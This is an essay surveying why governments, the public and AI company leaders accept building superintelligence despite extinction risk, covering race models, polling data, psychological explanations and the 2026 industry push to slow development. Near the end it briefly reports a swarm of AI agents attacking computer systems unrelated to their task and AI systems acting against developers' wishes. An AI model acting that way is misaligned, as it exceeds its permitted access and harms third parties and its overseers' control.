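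*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that governments face a trust dilemma, because the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason for restraint. People want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to defeat any army. But a system that powerful would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and their rivals would have good reason to attack or spy on the project before it was finished. On these assumptions, an informed government should prefer mutual restraint. The paper also considers inspection realistic, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the ordinary economy.

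Roussel and colleagues work out when each description applies. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which carries none. The choice depends on how bad losing control would be compared with the prize for winning safely. It also depends on the size of the frontrunner's lead, how much the loser suffers, and how sure both are that anyone can build superintelligence.

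If the two governments think that losing control would do little harm, they both race. If they think it would do enough harm, they both pause, even without an agreement. If they expect a level of harm in between, they may face a trust dilemma, where the outcome depends on diplomacy. Or the frontrunner may pause out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Opponents of a slowdown fear that last case, and the model shows that it can happen. But it also shows that two rivals won't necessarily race. Pausing becomes more attractive if the loser would suffer less, or if both sides are unsure whether superintelligence is possible.

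The model probably makes a moratorium look better than it should, because it treats a pause as free of risk. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The authors admit that there currently seems to be little room for one, because governments act on the danger they perceive, but expect that room to grow as fear of losing control of AI spreads.

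### The US government's case and the case for slowing together

Trump gave the best-known version of the rivalry argument on 13 September 2026, after several company leaders had called for a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as wanting to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. But he attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Judging by these remarks, he is closer to disbelieving the warnings than to accepting the risk and wanting AI built anyway.

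Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came closer to accepting the danger. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. A strong argument against stopping alone is that China is investing heavily and may not keep an agreement, so a unilateral pause would give up the lead, and with it some influence over how the technology develops, without removing the danger.

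The argument that someone will build AI in any case is much weaker against countries stopping together than against one stopping alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, told interviewers that it "should be easy" to agree with China on mutual slowing, since people there were looking at the same problems. Otherwise, he said, the two countries would be running an equally dangerous race. If both countries comply with a mutual slowdown, neither falls behind, so Trump's objection applies only if China refuses or cheats.

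At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The paper suggests starting with the conditions under which work could resume, and surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks and remedies they agree on. A treaty that included such conditions would express conditional support for building AI.

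Trump has not ruled out cooperation with China. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in May, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", but gave no details. Before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, called for a treaty to end the race. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant cooperation unlikely until a major incident occurs.

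Superville and Tang report that David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company leaders that they could avoid superintelligence most easily by agreeing not to build it. Sacks meant this as a challenge to their calls for regulation, but it also undermines the claim that nobody can stop the technology. A handful of American companies lead the field, and if they could agree to hold back, *s* depends partly on them.

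### Whether people who expect AI come to want it

Most Americans expect superintelligence but don't want it under present conditions. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 67% thought someone would develop "superhuman" AI and 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it. A larger share, 75%, expected AI at the level of a human expert, and 15% did not. Yet nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

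The pollsters classed 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Even if all of them expected it to arrive, another 51% of adults must have expected it too.

Expecting AI and wanting it even seem to pull in opposite directions. The survey tested what people knew about the abilities of current AI systems and divided them into three groups:

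| Knowledge of current AI | Expect superhuman AI | Want it never, or only once it is safe | Bought in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 77% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% | 15% |
| Low | 54% | 49% | 23% |

Support for unrestricted development is higher, at 46%, among people who describe themselves as advanced or expert users of AI. But they are less likely to expect superhuman AI than people who claim only a working knowledge (59% against 70%). In both comparisons, the group more likely to expect superhuman AI is less enthusiastic.

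Comparisons between groups can't show how any one person reasons. Some people may well have come to favour AI because they consider it inevitable. If this were common, though, the best-informed group should be more willing to let companies proceed, but it is less willing. For most people, believing that AI is coming seems to be a reason to want rules for it.

The rivalry argument for superhuman AI has more appeal, but it doesn't persuade many people to want it built quickly either. In the same survey, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64% wanted it developed only once it is safe or not at all, at least 23% must have held both views.

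In a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in December 2025, about 8 in 10 preferred careful AI development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Only 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, so at least some voters who were not especially worried also preferred caution. The question didn't measure whether voters thought AI was inevitable.

Voters may have found it easy to choose care because the question didn't say that the country would lose its lead as a result. Change Research, a US polling firm, did mention that consequence when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted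 to develop it as quickly as possible.

### What people think about China and agreements

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The share who called it extremely or very important rose from 26% of adults under 30 to 56% of those aged 65 and over. This supports the suspicion that older voters in the Fox News poll chose rapid development because of China rather than because they had less time left to live.

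In Pew's survey, 12% of respondents thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Someone who believes China is already ahead has less reason to think an American pause would prevent superintelligence. They may also think the United States has less of a lead to protect.

No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they would support a slowdown if China did the same. The closest match is an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, probably several years old. At first, 19% of respondents preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66% preferred limits. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and 50% still wanted limits.

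The threat of China therefore raised support for speed by 14 percentage points, and the people it persuaded made up about four in ten of those who ended up choosing speed. Some of them would presumably change back if they were sure that China had stopped, so they would fail the second test for the "build it anyway" stance. The 19% who wanted speed before anyone mentioned China are more likely to want AI for its own sake, though some may already have had China in mind.

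In the same poll, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. But people can distrust a government's promises and still support a treaty that lets inspectors check them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. A pollster could test this by asking, "If inspectors could confirm that China had stopped building more powerful AI, should the United States stop too?" Respondents who said no, and who also believed that AI could cause extinction, would want it built for reasons other than rivalry.

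## People who see the danger but have not weighed it

Many people who call AI dangerous and still want it built may never have weighed one view against the other. If so, arguments about longer lives, future generations or China do not explain why they hold both. The evidence is indirect, because no pollster seems to have asked people how much they have thought about this. But several findings suggest that most of the public seldom thinks about the danger.

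The most striking evidence comes from the poll that Jain describes, which The Argument, a US magazine, ran among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, because 25% called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity ranked it much the same as other voters did. Of those who called extinction likely, about 7% put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). If the two answers were unrelated, about 25% of voters (27% × 94%) would call extinction likely and leave AI out of their top two, which matches the poll's result.

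### Low salience is not indifference

Salience is how much an issue occupies a person's attention and affects choices such as voting. AI had low salience in The Argument's poll, but each voter could name only two issues. Someone struggling to pay rent may put the cost of living first and still be horrified by the thought of extinction.

Other issues that people feel strongly about also rank low in such polls. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 45% of voters named the cost of living as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country, while 4% named AI and 2% each named abortion and gun rights. Leaving abortion out of the top two doesn't mean a voter doesn't care about it. The question also asked about the biggest issue "today", which gives people a reason to leave out a disaster they expect in ten years.

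Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because an issue can beat all three and still decide very few votes. In Puck's poll, AI was also ahead of guns and abortion, and only two points behind climate change. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), from the November midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, which left roughly 3 in 10 for everything else, including AI.

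The ranking is even weaker evidence of whether people want AI built. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 77% of adults wanted companies to stop or slow down. If only 6% of the adults polled would put AI in their top two, at least 71% must want restraint and rank AI low. Most people, then, give AI low priority and have a mild preference for caution that they rarely act on.

Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. If a single event could change people's minds about AI in the same way, they probably haven't weighed the risk and decided to accept it.

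### What people name without a prompt

Someone who has thought about extinction from AI should be fairly likely to mention it when asked what could end humanity, but few people did in a 2024 survey. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

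A year earlier, about 17% of Britons had chosen AI from YouGov's list of possible causes. The list seems to have raised the figure for AI in particular, because the figure for climate change was lower in YouGov's poll (38%) than in the later survey. Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find the danger plausible when someone mentions it, or they may think of it and worry about looking silly. Only the first explanation would mean that they had not weighed the danger.

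Americans now mention AI much more often. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has repeatedly put almost the same question to online samples of 300 US adults:

| Survey | Named AI among three likely causes of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

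The last increase followed a summer of news about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Because the samples are small, the true rise since December 2025 could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The group warns that some respondents did not take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. The trend is more convincing, and it makes the 2024 British figure a poor guide to opinion today.

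Two thirds of the latest sample did not name AI, though some of them may have thought three other dangers more likely. People who don't mention extinction may still know about the risk. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers brought up existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, though researchers have presumably heard the arguments.

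The Observatory adds that people who do name AI often support strict measures such as a government-mandated pause. It gives no figures, but if this is right, many people will move away from the "build it anyway" stance once they begin to think about the danger.

### Possible psychological reasons

People can believe in a danger and still give it little thought. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues propose three reasons: people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological theories they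 use apply to AI. Two other possible reasons are that the danger seems distant in time and that people are insensitive to the size of a loss.

A German survey makes it possible to check some of these ideas. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 1,100 adults 15 statements each, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next ten years. Participants rated how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Here are some of the average ratings, on scales from −100 to +100:

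| In ten years, AI … | Public: likely | Public: risky | Public: good or bad | Experts: likely | Experts: good or bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 | −76 | −81 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | 40 | −44 | −22 | −48 |
| escapes human control | 18 | 57 | −46 | −24 | −51 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | 49 | −22 | −6 | −4 |
| monitors our private life | 56 | 67 | −51 | 61 | −67 |
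| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −34 | 57 | 3 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | 15 | −28 | −28 | −9 |

### Distance in time

If people neglect the danger from AI because it seems far away, those who expect powerful AI soon should be more worried. Some people do give this reason. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey from that year in which Americans who disagreed with the statement explained why. About 36% of them said other problems mattered more, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. One wrote that he couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably.

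This is direct evidence about AI, but it covers a small group. Only 31% of the sample disagreed with the statement, so about 7% of everyone surveyed gave distance in time as a reason. Some of them probably did not believe in the danger. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, so fewer people may find the argument convincing now.

The German data only weakly support distance as an explanation. Statements that people thought likely to come true within ten years were not rated as clearly riskier than the others. People who expected more of the statements to come true saw somewhat more risk, but the correlation was only 0.21, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

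### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by avoiding the subject or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. If the theory is right, many people will turn away from warnings about extinction, and a warning could make someone who already likes AI even keener on it.

The research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite for this is about other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care and the effects of advertising. In a well-known experiment used to support the theory, Americans who had just written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it. Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat the experiment for *Many Labs 4* (2022), but the laboratories did not find the effect.

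Some of the evidence on AI also goes against the theory that people are generally reluctant to think about death. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. Searches for AI regulation rose too. People were seeking out a story about death. A stranger's death may be easier to think about than one's own, but a general reluctance can't be the whole explanation.

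### The size of the loss

People's concern often grows much more slowly than the harm. In a 1992 study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people respond to AI this way, we would expect them to find extinction hardly worse than far smaller harms.

The German public's answers fit this prediction closely. On average, people rated the destruction of humanity about as bad as AI making people lonely (−43 and −44). Doubts about whether AI could destroy humanity should not have affected this rating, because they were asked to assume that it would happen. The experts rated destruction much worse than loneliness (−81 and −48).

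These averages are quite uncertain, since only about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each statement. Careless answers would also pull an extreme rating towards zero. Even so, insensitivity to scale has better support from AI research than most of the other explanations. It could also explain why Coleman and colleagues' respondents gave extinction no higher priority after an exercise that made its scale more vivid.

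### Exponential growth

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. If an ability doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times as great after ten years. Someone who assumes each year will bring the same gain as the first would expect it to be only 11 times as great. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes stories of rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic, so people dismiss them. The experiments behind the claim tested how well people judge growth in general, not what they expect from AI.

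A failure to imagine powerful AI does not seem to be the main reason people give it little attention. In the German survey, the public was more inclined than the experts to believe the most dramatic statements, that AI would become more intelligent than humans, escape human control and destroy humanity within ten years. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, two thirds of Americans expected superhuman AI. Many people may still misjudge how suddenly it could arrive.

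### No personal connection

Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have no memories to connect it with. Trippenbach and colleagues base this explanation on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The effect concerns memory, so it doesn't show that people worry only about things that affect them personally. But if personal connection matters, warnings about jobs and children should move people more than warnings about extinction.

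In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans read sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive and ranked existential risk fourth.

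This evidence is about AI, but it comes from comparing only a few messages that the researchers wrote themselves. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message that came last could still persuade many people. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A personal connection may therefore make people worry about AI without making them want the government to act.

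In the German ratings, people thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs (46) but unlikely that it would threaten their own careers (−18). Someone who thinks about extinction the same way may accept that humanity is in danger without quite imagining that she and her children would die.

That distance may be shrinking, at least for work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of US workers who worry technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two most exposed to AI. This fits the idea that people want restrictions once a threat becomes concrete, but it doesn't show that losing a job to AI would make anyone think harder about extinction.

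### People who like AI see less danger in it

Another common habit of mind, the affect heuristic, should make the "build it anyway" stance rarer. People judge a technology by how they feel about it, so those who like it see large benefits and small risks, and those who dislike it see the reverse. The stance usually requires believing in both a serious danger and a large benefit.

The best evidence for cause and effect comes from other technologies. Finucane and colleagues found in 2000 that telling people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power could make it seem less risky, even though they had learned nothing new about its risks.

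As expected, Brauner and colleagues found that members of the German public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a strong correlation of −0.64. People rated different statements, so some of the correlation may reflect who happened to get the gloomier ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 14% of people would be in the top half for both risk and benefit, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. Among the experts, the correlation was −0.30, which would put about 20% in the top half for both. The experts seem more able, or more willing, to see AI as both dangerous and useful.

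These figures also allow a rough check of the earlier estimate that 10 to 20 percent of Americans would give both answers. With a correlation of −0.64, people who see above-average risk are about 40 percent as likely as others to see above-average benefits. If the same ratio applied to support for continuing development, about 12 percent of Politico's sample would see at least a moderate risk and want development to continue. But people may see benefits in AI without wanting it built, and Germans may differ from Americans.

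People who see both risks and benefits in AI tend to favour it slightly, because benefits counted about twice as much as risks in the German public's overall judgements. Under the published equation, someone who rates both risk and benefit at +60 would give AI an overall value of about +17. This applies to AI in general. Nothing suggests that people think a useful product can outweigh extinction, and respondents rated the destruction of humanity as both harmful and useless.

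Brauner and colleagues say that their method captured emotional reactions rather than careful weighing. If a single feeling produces both the risk rating and the benefit rating, most people never weigh one against the other, whether they favor AI or oppose it. People who report both a large risk and a large benefit may have thought about AI more carefully than most, or they may have answered each question without considering their earlier answers.

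### Trust that someone will deal with it

People might also believe in the danger but leave it to experts or the government, as most passengers leave the safety of a plane to its crew. They could want AI built without accepting much risk, because they expect someone else to remove it. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 9% of those who disagreed with the statement said that humans would keep AI under control. They made up under 3% of the whole sample, and many of them probably saw no danger in the first place.

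Few people seem to trust the companies enough for this to explain much. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five Western countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People may not trust governments much more. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% of Americans worried that the government had no plan for AI displacing entire industries, though that question was about jobs. The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted independent safety standards presumably would not rely on the companies' own precautions, but they may trust outside experts to set and enforce better ones.

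Distrust can also keep people from weighing the danger. Many of the Seismic Foundation's respondents described AI as something that happens to them. People who feel that way have little reason to work out how much risk they would accept, since they don't expect anyone to ask them. If a pollster does, their answer may reflect resignation more than a wish to see AI built.

Trust in whoever is in power may matter too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Fear of death and poor intuition for large numbers presumably affect both groups, so they can't easily explain the gap. Liberals may have become more worried partly because they don't trust the Trump administration to handle AI, and conservatives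 may have stayed calmer because they trust it more.

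## How AI developers' reasons compare with the public's

The people who run the leading AI companies have warned for years that AI could end humanity, and have kept building it. They share some of the public's reasons for going ahead, such as the hope of curing disease and fear of a rival. They also think the danger will be smaller if they take part, which is a reason few other people can give.

### What the leaders have said

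Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Elon Musk did not, but two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He founded xAI the same year.

Amodei has explained his views at the greatest length. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That figure covers more than extinction, since he also worries about terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called misaligned AI a real risk but denied that disaster was inevitable or even probable. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively.

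In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He gives two reasons for taking part in AI development. The first is that if companies like his held back, humanity would lose these benefits, or authoritarian governments would have AI to themselves. The second is that a company that builds carefully and still makes money can push its competitors to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top".

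In a blog post in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, in an email made public years later in a lawsuit between them, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. By June 2025, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he focused mostly on benefits such as faster science and cheap energy, though he still thought developers should solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

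Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) figure because a number would suggest a precision nobody has, but he said the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. His main reason for building AI is what it could do for science. He has long described DeepMind's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and in 2025 he said AI might help end all disease within a decade or so.

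Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. In June 2025 he told young founders that AI was going to happen whether he worked on it or not, and that he would rather take part than watch. He expects AI and robots to make work optional. When xAI launched a new model that July, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

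The founders often distrusted existing developers. Altman wanted an alternative to Google. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, and Musk presented xAI as a third option alongside OpenAI and Google. Each may have been right about the others, but together they changed a field with one leading laboratory into one with four competitors.

### From rejecting a slowdown to asking for one

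In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. If the democracies kept advanced chips from those countries, he said, they could gain a few years' lead and use it to build more carefully.

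The industry's position then changed within months. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a 4 June report in which Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and asked the major laboratories to slow down or pause for a time.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in late July, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. As quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate one. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

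Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than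 I disagree", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

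In 2023 he thought a pause was pointless, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories, including Google's, endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours that Saturday. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports that Altman and Musk supported it.

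Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, which may need government help because of legal obstacles. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In September, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and did not promise to slow down alone. At the end of November, Amodei disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

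On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic, a signatory of the center's 2023 statement, is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the new statement's signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they can agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict but disagree about which should change.

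### Whether the leaders still hold the stance

Amodei still holds the weak form of the "build it anyway" stance for most AI. He believes in the danger, and his critics remind him of it far more often than pollsters remind voters. He also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he would keep building while some of the danger remains. He would regard a world without AI as a loss even if no rival existed, so he is not merely resigned to it.

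He is more cautious about AI that improves itself, and his position on it is closer to conditional support. He thinks companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". His November proposals include a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Amodei also wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. If he would hold back a model until the evaluators approved it, his support for building it is conditional. If he would release it after a reasonable delay even without their approval, he accepts whatever risk is left. People outside Anthropic may not find out which is true until evaluators reject a model the company wants to release.

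If Altman and Musk sincerely endorsed a slowdown, they can't hold the strong form, because people who hold it oppose one. It is hard to know how sincere they were, because a company loses little by supporting a slowdown that would also bind its competitors, and nothing until the rules exist. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says in its headline that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

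Some people inside the companies sound more like conditional supporters than their employers do. Pachocki and Paul Christiano both help run OpenAI, which is trying to build superintelligence, but neither thinks companies should simply go ahead. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment.

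### Why taking part can look safer than staying out

Suppose a developer thinks the risk of extinction is 25% if her company doesn't build AI and 20% if it does, because the company would invent safety methods that others copy. By her estimates, the company would prevent an expected 400 million deaths (5% of eight billion) by building AI. She can believe this even if she expects no benefits from AI and would rather nobody built it.

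A voter with the same beliefs faces a different choice, because a pollster who asks him whether development should continue or pause is asking about the whole industry. If he thinks an effective pause would cut the risk from 20% to 2%, supporting development means accepting another 18 percentage points of risk, and he needs large benefits to justify that.

| | Developer: should my company take part? | Voter: should development continue? |
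| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk if yes | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if no | 25% | 2% |
| Effect of yes | 5 points safer | 18 points more dangerous |
| Are benefits needed to justify yes? | No | Yes |

AI developers and members of the public may both tell a pollster that AI could kill everyone and that work on it should continue. The developers' reason is that they think they would build AI more safely than a rival, which applies to voters only if they think the same of their own country. Voters can lower the risk by supporting safety rules, as most do, but simply saying that work should continue does not make AI safer.

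Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that care can reduce the risk, but some will remain however careful everyone is, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

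The argument for taking part also fails when a company leader opposes a halt for everyone, as Amodei did in January. He was then answering the same question voters face, whether everyone should stop, and had to argue that such a halt was impossible.

Some evidence suggests that running a leading AI company gives a person influence over the risk. A critic who didn't run one could hardly have persuaded three rivals to endorse a slowdown in a single day. But a new company also adds competition, which can increase the danger. If the developer in the example raises the risk by six points by making her rivals hurry, she has made things worse despite her safety research. Nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic. Coxon shared many of Amodei's beliefs about the danger, and after three years inside two of the companies he decided that neither was acting responsibly.

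### Benefits, rivals and confidence in safety work

Developers and the public hope for much the same benefits, above all better medicine. But developers expect the cures to come from the same powerful systems they fear. Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He soon concluded that AI powerful enough to do this could also do great harm. Voters who think only of medical tools may never have had to weigh the cures against that danger.

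Rivalry matters more to developers than to voters. Both groups may fear China, and Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But AI companies also compete with each other for customers and investors, and voters have little reason to care whether Anthropic or OpenAI wins.

Company leaders also trust safety work more than the public does. In January Amodei was optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, public disclosure of problems and new laws could together deal with the danger. His researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike traits from their training text. He therefore doubts that an AI would simply seek power single-mindedly, but he thinks models could become dangerous in stranger ways.

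Critics want more than this. Haggstrom complains that Amodei appeals to his experience of building AI without explaining what it has taught him, and thinks Amodei owes the public his reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Hubinger and Pachocki, who know the safety research firsthand, are less confident than Amodei was in January.

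More people distrust AI developers' intentions than trust them, so members of the public who see the danger and still want development to continue must mostly have reasons other than trust in the developers.

### Money and ambition

Developers can gain far more from AI than most people can. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf (2026) adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the sale. The call for a pause in June had a similar problem, because Anthropic had reportedly filed for the share sale a few days earlier.

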